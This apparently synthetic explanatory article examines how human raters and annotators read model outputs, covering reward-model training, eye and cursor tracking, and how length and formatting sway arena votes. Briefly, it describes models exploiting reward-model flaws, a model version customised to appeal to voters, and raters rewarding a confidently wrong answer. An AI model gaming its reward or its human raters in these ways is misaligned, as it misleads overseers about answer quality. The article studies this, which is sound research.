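# Where human reviewers direct their attention when overseeing model outputs

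## Who reviews model outputs and how their attention is measured

People review the output of language models, programs that write text by predicting one word after another, for two main purposes. Developers collect human judgements to train a model or compare it with other models, and people who use a model at work read its drafts before relying on them. Both kinds of reviewer have limited time, which they divide among an answer's layout, its wording and the truth of its claims. Attention here means human effort, not the attention layers inside a neural network.

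Suppose someone asks a model for the basic facts about the Suez Canal and receives this:

The Suez Canal joins the Mediterranean Sea to the Red Sea through Egypt, sparing ships the long voyage around Africa. A company led by the French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps built the canal, which opened on 17 November 1869.

The output gives the wrong date for the canal's opening, which was 17 November 1869. The text is grammatical, tidily laid out and confident in tone, and a reviewer could not detect the mistake from the page alone.

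A preference rater reads two answers to the same request and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training models from human judgements, describes both paid raters and ordinary users doing this work. On an early interface built by the AI company Anthropic, a paid worker held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies. ChatGPT has sometimes shown its users two replies, and visitors to Arena, a public website for comparing models, vote on pairs and can declare a tie. Some forms ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points, though Anthropic's early work reduced the eight-point ratings to a win or loss before training. The rater only has to choose, and none of these formats requires her to check a fact such as a date first.

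An error annotator marks whether, or where, the output contains a specified kind of fault. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used ten yes-or-no questions, including whether a response was ungrammatical, repeated itself, went off topic or was factually incorrect. The canal answer should be marked yes for factual incorrectness and no for the other nine. Annotation can also be much more detailed. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, worked with scientists who assessed a system's answers about papers they had written, and identified 20 error patterns from the assessments.

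An editor has to make the answer usable. Here that means changing one digit, and the only hard part is knowing which one. If she misses it, the false date is published under her name or her employer's.

### From a choice to a trained model

Preference raters' choices have the widest effect, because developers turn them into training data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of model answers. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that reply. It was correct, but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious, and the stored label records only that the participant preferred it.

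To get from wins to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score *r*, and the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. (Style control, a refinement of the formula, adds terms for length and format.)

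A reward model supplies scores for answers that nobody has compared. Lambert sets out the usual construction. Developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of a request and an answer into a single number. They then adjust the whole thing to reduce a penalty, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

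The penalty for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

These formulas use only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every score changes no prediction, so a score doesn't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, a feature's weight can be learned only from pairs in which the two answers differ on it. If both answers give the same wrong date for the opening of the canal, 1867, the date cancels out. Even if the rater spotted the mistake in both, her choice carries no information about it. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any general sense, only better than the alternative on the screen.

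The last step trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, *x* is a request and *y* is π's answer. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the probabilities π assigns to answers move away from those of a reference version π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the same model before this stage, and τ sets the weight of this penalty. Developers include it because the reward model imperfectly reproduces human judgement, and a model trained only to maximise the reward can end up exploiting the reward model's flaws. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the raters' choices directly, without a reward model. In both approaches those choices are the only human judgement used at this stage, so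 a property that never affected a choice can influence training only through other properties that occur alongside it.

### What it costs to check

A reader can judge the layout, grammar and tone of the canal answer from the page alone, but to judge the date she must already know it or look it up. Checking effort is the time and outside evidence a reviewer needs to establish whether a property is as it should be. It varies among the properties of a single answer. Checking the date takes one search. Checking a cited source takes longer because someone has to open it and find the passage. To check code, someone has to run it, preferably on awkward inputs as well as easy ones.

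The boundary is somewhat blurred. A reviewer can check a 200-word limit from the page alone but has to do some counting, while two contradictory dates can reveal a factual error with no effort. The boundary also depends on the reviewer, since a historian of Egypt would probably question "1867" without being prompted.

Annotators' disagreements are one sign that some errors take more effort to check than others. When several annotators marked the same outputs for Hosking and colleagues, their agreement on whether a model had refused to answer reached 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. Hosking and colleagues attribute the gap to effort, because a refusal is more obvious than a factual error. We would also expect this gap if some annotators looked things up and others guessed.

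The errors that need outside evidence to catch are often small. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) breaks down 59 expert-confirmed hallucinations (statements that a model presents as fact without support) in answers about heart treatment. Twenty-five were wrong numerical thresholds, which look just like correct ones, and another 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Models also seem prone to errors about dates. In the 400 real conversations behind *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), questions about dates, times and calendars tied with mathematics for the highest rate of hallucination, at 60%, although that figure describes the models in the sample and does not indicate how current ones perform.

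When someone uses a model at work, the time they spend checking its output reduces the time it saves them. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested three AI tools on journalists' document work, warns that verifying the output against the source documents may cancel the efficiency gain.

### Four meanings of attention

Saying that a rater who passes the canal answer "wasn't paying attention" could mean several things. Her eyes may never have rested on "1867", she may have spent very little time on the answer, or the date may not have affected her verdict. She may also have read the date, cared about it and failed to notice that it was false. Researchers measure each of these with a separate instrument, and much confusion comes from treating a measurement of one as a measurement of another.

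An eye tracker records fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in a word, and the jumps between them. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) tracked 24 people in a laboratory as they chose between answers, and computed the number of fixations on each word, the length of the first fixation and the total time. Mouse tracking can provide similar data without a laboratory. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker et al., 2025) blurred all the text on the screen and let the cursor reveal it a little at a time, so the cursor's path showed what people read. This is an unnatural way to read, and some participants complained that it slowed them down. Ordinary mouse movements, with nothing blurred, are a less precise measure of reading. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) logged mouse movements and webcam gaze about ten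 times a second, and found that the two moved together on longer answers, where people have to scroll, but only weakly on short ones.

An eye tracker doesn't show what the reader did with the word. A long look at "1867" may mean careful checking or confusion. It may also mean very little, since Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that longer words drew longer looks, with a correlation of 0.43 between word length and total reading time. A rater who knows the right date can catch the error in a single fixation, and one who opens an encyclopaedia in another window does her most careful work where the tracker doesn't record it. De Langis and colleagues give two possible interpretations for several of their own measures. A rater who skips much of the text may be careless or may face an easy choice, and one whose gaze takes a long route between the answers may be undecided or cautious.

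**Time spent.** Almost any rating website can log how long a person stays on an answer, but that time covers several activities. Chang and colleagues had to estimate and remove the time people spent typing their next question or filling in ratings. Their instructions also required at least 90 seconds per conversation, which set a minimum time regardless of what the reader was doing. More time doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. In the blurred-text experiment, pairs of raters who disagreed had read more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds a word compared with 315). Whether people spend longer on the answer they prefer also depends on the measure. Chang and colleagues' users spent more time on the answer they liked, whereas the laboratory readers looked longer, per word, at the one they rejected.

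Edit logs are more specific because they tie the time to an action. An editor who changes 1867 to 1869 has caught the error, but if she leaves the line alone, the log looks the same whether she checked and approved it or never read it.

Researchers estimate how much a property weighs in a reviewer's verdict by regression, a statistical method that finds how much the verdict tends to change when that property changes and the others stay fixed. Psychologists call this policy capturing. Across 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of people for overall scores from 1 to 5 and a different group to mark whether each of ten kinds of error was present. They then used regression to predict the scores from the marks, so each weight was the expected drop in score when that error was present. Refusals had the largest weight, factual errors had a much smaller one, and four kinds of error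 had none.

The four error types with zero weight, which include harmful content and bad grammar, were also the rarest. Each appeared in under 1% of outputs, and a regression can hardly detect how much people mind a fault they almost never see. The small weight on factual errors is also ambiguous, because the annotators who marked errors could miss some. A false date that nobody marked is counted as correct, so indifference to errors looks much the same as failure to notice them. But in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025), which studies the explanations that models give for their answers, correctness was among the best predictors of what people preferred. A weight depends on both the raters and the outputs, so it may not carry over to other outputs.

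How well reviewers' ratings appear to match their stated priorities also depends on how the researcher measures each quality. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with the 29,347 ratings they later gave in 2023. Factuality averaged 88.7 out of 100 in stated importance, just behind helpfulness. Yet length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to represent the surveyed qualities. People who prioritised a quality did favour answers from models that *other participants* had perceived as strong on it, so the result from the text measures does not necessarily mean that raters misjudged their own priorities. The study draws on the lens model from the psychology of judgement, in which a reader cannot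 observe a quality such as "informative" directly and infers it from cues such as length or detail. A regression on the cues may therefore attribute a preference for information to length, and it cannot establish which of the two the rater had in mind.

To measure which errors reviewers catch, researchers need to know in advance where the errors are, and the direct way is to plant them. If a researcher puts 20 false dates into a batch of answers and a reviewer flags 14 of them, her catch rate is 70%. Researchers also need her false alarm rate, the share of correct items she wrongly flags, because a reviewer who flags every date catches every false one. Managers also use planted errors to supervise reviewers.

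A check with planted errors shows only whether reviewers notice errors of that kind. Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different request, and people rated them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. In a second experiment with a similar set-up, however, annotators reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found by carefully labelling a sample. Reviewers can spot a mismatched answer by reading it, but they need evidence to identify a factual error such as a wrong year.

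Using natural errors avoids the problem of artificial ones, but someone must first establish the truth, which is expensive and fallible. In the cardiology audit, only 284 of 606 flagged instances were real hallucinations, and 235 were mistakes by the verifier. Instructions also affect how many errors reviewers catch. Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched ten scientists, none of whom had helped write the error list, assess answers about their own papers. The scientists readily found wrong and incomplete statements without the list, but it appeared to help them see problems they had missed, especially subtle hallucinations and faulty citations.

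## How raters read two competing answers

A rater reads the request, then one answer and then the other, and often rereads something before voting. De Langis and colleagues recorded this sequence with their blurred-text method. They drew 1,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic collected to train an early assistant to be helpful, leaving out the longest tenth. They recruited 300 people to judge ten pairs each, so three people judged every pair. The average trial contained 356 words, with 84 in the prompt (the user's request and any conversation before it) and the rest split fairly evenly between the two answers.

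De Langis and colleagues asked people to read both answers carefully and choose the more helpful one, and told them they could re-read anything. A visit to the prompt or an answer counted only if the cursor stayed there for at least a second. In 54% of trials, people returned to the prompt or an answer after leaving it. They returned to the answer they went on to choose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the answer they rejected in 25.4%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose. The researchers interpret this as a last check before submitting, in which people prefer to confirm that their favourite is good rather than that the other answer is bad.

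Most people re-read in some of their ten trials but not all. They re-read no more when the two answers were close in meaning than when they were far apart.

### Where the reading stops

Raters seldom skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on, especially in answers they rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words of a rejected answer and 15.6 of a chosen one. Many raters seem to make up their minds partway through and see no need to finish the weaker answer.

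In the same experiment, coverage, the share of words on which the cursor rested for at least 160 milliseconds, averaged 55% for the answers and 59% for the prompts. A rater could score 55% and still understand every sentence, because readers take in "a", "the" and other predictable words in passing. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, who used an eye tracker and ordinary unblurred text, found that about half of all words received no fixation. (The skip counts must use a narrower definition, since 55% coverage of a 130-word answer leaves out nearly 60 words.) The position of the gaps is better evidence than their number, because short, predictable words occur throughout a text and so cannot easily explain why skipping increases towards the end.

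Chang and colleagues saw a similar focus on early text in a more natural setting. Their 59 online workers picked topics that were meant to be recognisable but unfamiliar, and asked at least three questions of their own about each. They read replies from models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, either one at a time or two side by side. People soon reached the end of short answers and went back over the text, but with longer answers they stayed on the early part and advanced slowly.

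People also got through the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. Their gaze concentrated on the end of the first line and the start of the next few in the left-hand answer, but on the opening words in the right-hand one. These patterns are averages over very irregular reading paths. Some people read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and some barely read the answer at all.

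To learn whether an answer's structure affects where people look, Chang and colleagues also told the models, at random, to reply in bullet points. Knowing whether a model had received this instruction didn't improve their later predictor of people's votes, and they left that variable out. This result covers only votes, so a list could still draw readers' eyes to the start of every item without changing which answer wins.

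### Re-reading, looping and agreement

The three people who judged each pair for de Langis and colleagues often disagreed. The usual summary is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement that random voting would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha was 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is random voting. If each answer wins about half the time, random votes disagree in 50% of comparisons, so an alpha of 0.25 means two raters disagreed in about 37% of them. The new votes matched the original dataset's labels 59% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had reported 63% agreement with their own annotators, so the blurred text doesn't seem to have made people much less consistent.

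Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while looping (going back and forth between the two answers) was more common among raters who disagreed. Looping occurred in about 18% of trials. It always involves re-reading, but most re-reading is a single return, usually to the favourite. A rater who does this probably has a preference already, and if one answer is clearly better, other raters will have the same preference. A rater who loops hasn't found a clear winner, so a second rater can easily prefer the other answer.

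On this account, the pair produces both the reading pattern and the disagreement, so making raters re-read wouldn't necessarily make them agree. De Langis and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that deliberate review is associated with better annotation. Their data can't show whether re-reading helps, because raters chose whether to do it. Skimming was not associated with disagreement, since coverage was 58% among raters who agreed and 57% among those who didn't. But raters can agree and still all miss a false sentence because they stopped reading before it.

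In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) asked raters how sure they were of their choices, although the raters compared images rather than texts. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images beside the prompt that had produced them, chose one image from each pair and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They switched their gaze between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. A simple classifier using only the number of switches separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common category and 58% for a classifier that used response time. This supports the view that looping reflects indecision.

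In the same recordings, people divided their gaze evenly between the two images until about a second before the key press. Their gaze then shifted towards the image they were about to choose, and by the moment of decision they were looking at it about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade, and it looked much the same at every level of confidence.

Over the whole trial, people looked at the chosen image only slightly longer than the other, 2.30 seconds against 2.13. The last place a person looked predicted the choice with 76% accuracy, but the first place did not predict it. Part of the late shift in gaze toward the chosen image may be people looking at the option they are about to select. Text may not work the same way, since a person can take in a picture at a glance but needs far more than a second to read 130 words.

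### Does the preferred answer get the longer look?

For their eye-tracking dataset, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues selected 360 prompts from a public collection of ranked answers and took the two most contrasting answers to each. The answers averaged 58 words, short enough to fit on the screen. The 24 participants each judged 30 prompts and could skip topics they felt unqualified to assess. They read and rated one answer, then the other, before choosing between them.

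The 24 readers spent slightly more time per word on the rejected answers, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, and the number of fixations per word differed by about as much. Both differences reached about a quarter of a standard deviation on the pairs where the participants were unanimous. Word length can't explain them, because longer words attract longer looks and the preferred answers had the longer words. Clumsy wording might have slowed readers down. The rejected answers were also shorter, which might have contributed if people who finished a short text went over it again. The result is harder to interpret because the labels "preferred" and "rejected" come from the people who ranked the original collection, not from the 24 readers.

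This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that users spent longer on answers they liked. If a rater spends 60 seconds on a 200-word answer and 40 seconds on a 100-word answer, the long answer gets more time in total but less time per word (300 milliseconds against 400).

*Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a third set of measurements, a dataset called GREAT. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 38 university students as each read 15 pairs of model answers. The answers averaged 65 words and came from MT-Bench, a public set of comparisons with human verdicts. The researchers excluded mathematics and code and did not test comprehension. After reading each pair, the students had 30 seconds to say which answer they preferred and how strongly.

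Texts with better MT-Bench verdicts received more gaze time per unit of screen area and more backward eye movements, but less total fixation time. All three results could hold if the better texts were shorter. He et al. had predicted that better texts would receive less time per unit of area. Their coefficient shows the opposite, although they describe the result as support for the prediction.

Gaze data also improved only modestly on predictions from the text alone. The three eye measures together accounted for about 10% of the variation in the verdicts. A text-only measure of how unlikely the wording was according to a language model accounted for 6%, and all four measures together accounted for 12%. In a separate test on pairs where the students had a strong preference, adding gaze data raised a reward model's accuracy from 60.1% to 63.9%.

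Chang and colleagues found a larger improvement. Models given only the question and the two answers predicted users' votes with about 55% accuracy, barely better than chance, while a model that also used gaze and mouse records reached 64%. The mouse data contributed more than the webcam data. One useful predictor was how far a person read into an answer. People who read further were more likely to prefer that answer, although the effect levelled off at both ends. This may be because people keep reading an answer they like, or because reading more of it gives them more reasons to like it.

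Chang and colleagues then used such predictions to train eight small language models, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the results out of ten. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that also used mouse records raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data from webcams reduced the gain to 0.19, probably because the data were noisy. Reading behaviour can therefore improve a training signal, at least as scored by an automated judge, though no person has checked the answers.

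### Predicted gaze in reward models

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) used predicted gaze to train a reward model without making new eye-tracking recordings. Their method, GazeReward, uses software trained on earlier eye-tracking data to estimate how a typical reader would look at each word of a prompt and answer, for example how long they would look at it in total or when their eyes first land on it. A small network converts these estimates into the same kind of numerical representation that the reward model uses for words. The reward model receives both the gaze and word representations and is trained on ordinary preference pairs.

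With Llama 3 8B as the base model, the best versions raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 65.5% to 71.5% on one dataset and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another. A reward model built on Mistral 7B improved the most, from 41.2% to 60.5% on the RewardBench benchmark, but this gain should be treated with more caution because the model started unusually low, below the roughly 50% that a coin flip would have scored.

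Why this works is unclear. The software computes its estimates from text the reward model already has, so they add no information about the answers or the person who voted. They may make some properties of the text, such as how familiar or awkward the wording is, easier for the reward model to use. The extra trainable layers may also account for part of the gain, since the comparison model had no equivalent layers.

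The estimates are also imperfect substitutes for recorded eye movements. In the 24-person study, one of the same gaze predictors, run on the same answers, gave weaker differences between preferred and rejected answers than the real readers had shown. None of its differences on the unanimous pairs were statistically significant. Stebakov and Pershin (2025), in *How Well Can AI Models Generate Human Eye Movements During Reading?*, found that models of this general kind perform worse on unfamiliar genres and long sentences.

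Predicted gaze partly reflects how easy a text is to read. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues used it to steer a language model's writing, and an experiment with real readers confirmed that the texts were easier or harder to read as intended. But ease of reading is a poor guide to truth. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, but a gaze predictor would probably predict nearly the same reading time for 1867, which is equally long and about as common.

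### Reading AI text and human text

If people read AI-generated text differently from human writing, findings about one may not apply to the other. A Danish team tested this with Microsoft's Copilot (*RtR-AI*, 2025). They asked it for 600-word passages in the styles of Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard, chosen as easy, medium and difficult authors. They needed about 60 attempts to write a satisfactory prompt. *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable with human writing* (Brown, 2025) reports that 12 adults each read six texts, some original and some generated, and answered comprehension questions. The paper's abstract gives the number of participants as 13.

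Readers' eyes paused more briefly and more often on the generated passages, which the team considers closer to skimming. But their pupils were larger when they read the imitations of Andersen and Blixen than when they read the originals, and larger pupils usually indicate more effort or interest. The generated passages also had shorter sentences and fewer long words, so the briefer pauses may be due to simpler prose rather than authorship.

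In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) controlled the content more tightly but did not test human readers. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles without adding or omitting facts, and obtained 496 rewrites. They then used a model trained on existing eye-tracking data to estimate how long people would take to read each version. The rewrites were 2.7% shorter on average, and their predicted total reading time was 1.2% lower. But their predicted time per word was 1.6% higher, at 233.4 milliseconds against 229.9 for the originals. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, which slow readers down, but the words were also more predictable in context, which speeds readers up.

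These differences are much smaller than the error of the model that produced them. On human-written texts, its estimate of the average time per word was off by about 15 milliseconds per text, while the gap between originals and rewrites was 3.5 milliseconds. Averaging over 496 pairs removes much of the random error, but it wouldn't remove a consistent error on AI-generated prose. Such an error is possible because the model was trained only on data from people reading human writing.

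The results of the two comparisons also differ on word length. Copilot's imitations had fewer long words than the originals, while GPT-5.6's rewrites had longer words on average. The difference in reading effort between AI and human text probably depends on the model, the task and the human text used for comparison, and there may be no general rule about which is easier to read.

### From reading to checking

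Suppose a user asks for a short history of the Suez Canal. Answer A has four paragraphs, on what the canal joins, who built it, how it changed shipping and who has owned it. The last one contains this sentence:

Egypt nationalised the canal in 1958, and Britain, France and Israel invaded soon afterwards.

The correct year is 1956. Answer B covers the same ground without mistakes, but begins with a rambling sentence about how fascinating canals are.

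The rater reads the request and the first two paragraphs of A, then turns to B. B's opening irritates her, and she stops halfway through. She returns to the beginning of A, confirms that it is clear and well organised, and votes for it. She never sees the false date later in A. Her cursor record looks normal because she re-read, finished on her chosen answer and skipped more of the one she rejected. Two other raters might do the same, and all three votes would agree. The stored label marks A as better, and a reward model trained on it learns to score A, with its false date, above the accurate answer.

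If the sentence about 1958 is moved to the top of A, the rater reads it twice, once at the start and once when she returns to A. If she doesn't know the date and doesn't look it up, her vote and the resulting label stay the same, although an eye tracker would show the difference in her reading.

Reading a false claim is thus only the first of several steps towards catching it. The rater also has to doubt the claim, and then confirm that it is wrong:

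$$P(\text{catch})=P(\text{read})\times P(\text{doubt}\mid\text{read})\times P(\text{confirm}\mid\text{doubt})$$

If, hypothetically, 60% of raters reach the last paragraph, 20% of those doubt the date, and 75% of the doubters look it up successfully, 9% of all raters catch the error. If every rater read to the end and the other rates stayed the same, only 15% would catch it. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer, which might get more raters to read to the end but wouldn't make them doubt what they read there.

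Gaze and cursor records are evidence about the first term. These experiments can't measure the other two, because they mostly used model outputs without planting errors in them. Papadopoulos and colleagues removed image pairs with severe faults so that raters had to weigh subtle differences. Chang and colleagues deliberately offered unfamiliar topics, on which people have little basis for doubting an answer.

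A rater may look at a strange claim for a long time and still prefer the answer that contains it. In one example published by de Langis and colleagues, a user wanted flavourings for beef patties. One answer digressed into mayonnaise and said the most interesting thing about it is that "it's used as a weapon". The rater's cursor lingered on that phrase, but the rater chose that answer.

Chang and colleagues had workers judge factual accuracy by picking one checkable claim from each of two answers, searching for it online, and pasting in a link and a sentence that supported or contradicted it. They required the search because, they explained, errors are hard to spot at first glance, even in answers from a model as small as Llama 3.2 3B. They estimated that each pair would take 9 to 12 minutes, including some questions about overall quality. Students in the study by He and colleagues, who only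 had to read, spent an average of 21 seconds on a text.

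## How format and length sway votes

Experiments that track gaze or a cursor follow a few hundred readers at most. Public voting sites collect hundreds of thousands of votes but don't record what voters read. They keep both answers, so researchers can count the words, bold phrases and list items in each and estimate how strongly each feature is associated with winning. The usual method is style control, which extends the Bradley–Terry model.

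### How style control works

The researchers who ran Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, describe the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). A leaderboard needs one score per model rather than per answer, so they began with logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row with one column per model. The row holds 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for all others, and the outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The regression finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

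They then added columns for style. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' scores, each $z$ is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The regression estimates the scores and weights together. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the length term accounts for some of those wins, and the model's score is lower as a result. Ranking the models by $r$ therefore estimates how they would rank if their answers all had the same length and format.

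The result depends on how the researchers measure a difference. LMSYS divided the difference by the total:

$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}$$

This gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies from vote to vote. A $z$ of 1 is therefore a fairly ordinary difference for any feature, so the weights are comparable.

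A weight is easier to interpret as a change in the odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An increase of one standard deviation in a feature multiplies the odds by $e^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the feature's weight. Suppose bold text raises the odds by 19%. In an even contest, the odds go from 1 to 1.19, and the chance of winning rises from 50% to 1.19/2.19, or about 54%. If the model would have won 80% of the time without the bold text, its odds go from 4 to 4.76, and its chance of winning rises only to about 83%.

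### Arena's results on length, format and tone

In Arena's 2024 votes, length had a weight of 0.249, which means 28% higher odds of winning, or a 56% chance in an otherwise even contest. Lists had a weight of 0.031, headers 0.024 and bold text 0.019, which mean 2% or 3% higher odds each. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the weight of lists rose to 0.111 and that of bold text to 0.056. Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so these weights then included part of the association between length and votes.

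LMSYS had been trying to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top of the leaderboard while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

Style may not fully explain the votes. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, based on a reading of individual contests, noted GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks but also found that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals carried the largest weight in Hosking and colleagues' ratings, and they are usually short and plainly formatted. If a regression doesn't control for refusals, some of the dislike of them will appear as a preference for length and format.

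LMSYS adapted its approach from earlier work on AlpacaEval, a test judged by a language model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used a regression to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking did not yet control for length, so the AI judge had probably favoured long answers even more than human voters did.

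*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended Arena's regression to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. Very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and neutral tone −0.026, while emoji had almost no effect. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena had just disclosed, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta had customised this version of Maverick to appeal to human voters.

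Tone looks more powerful in simple win rates, which don't account for which model wrote the answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but a strong model with a cheerful manner would produce the same pattern. In an exception to the preference for warmth, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them and prefer the more forceful insult.

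### Votes in the middle of a chat

Arena's visitors come to compare models, but the leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) is built from votes by people who were using a chat application for their own purposes. The application occasionally offered them a second answer from another model and asked which they preferred. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer, so a few enthusiasts did not dominate the results.

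An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users could also call both answers good or both bad, so the two figures need not add up to 100%. Scale AI's version of style control used the differences in token count, number of format elements and loading time. Users favoured answers that were longer, more heavily formatted and slower to load.

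Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor missing from the regression could explain the result. Slow models may, for instance, do more work before answering. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before it answers fell from second to seventh. That correction is fair if users were rewarding the delay itself, but not if they were rewarding what the model worked out during it.

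Controlling for length lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers were among the longest, from fifth to tenth. Controlling for format raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI had shown o3's output unaltered, often with no formatting, so the model's low rank partly reflected how its text was displayed. With both controls applied, o3 was ninth again.

### Bold text and vocabulary in French votes

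The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government launched in October 2024. Users write a request, see answers from two anonymous models, continue the conversation if they wish, and vote. The study covers French conversations in which the user picked a winner. Because some users kept chatting after they voted, the researchers reconstructed the text visible at the time of the vote and measured only that.

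The format analysis covers 137,113 votes on 116 models. A second, joint analysis adds length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety, using the 127,092 votes that have all these measurements. The table shows how the odds of winning change with a one-standard-deviation difference, with model identities held fixed throughout.

| Format feature | On its own | With the other format features | With length and language as well |
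|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Most of the figures shrink from left to right because the features occur together. An answer with headers usually has bold text and lists too, so the figure for a feature analysed alone includes some of the others' effects. In the joint analysis, the effect of lists is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of bold text holds up best, shifting an even contest to about 53% to 47%.

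Variety of vocabulary had a stronger association with votes than any format feature, at +16.8%. It was measured by the moving-average type-token ratio, which is based on the number of different words in a stretch of text divided by the total number. In "the ship and the canal and the port", five of the eight words are different, so the ratio is 0.625. Longer texts repeat more words, so Zilinskas and colleagues moved a 50-token window through each answer and averaged the ratios. The result was almost unrelated to length, but it may still reflect content as well as style, since an answer full of specific names and technical terms uses more different words than a vague one. When the researchers excluded capitalised words, a rough way of removing names, the association fell to +13.3%.

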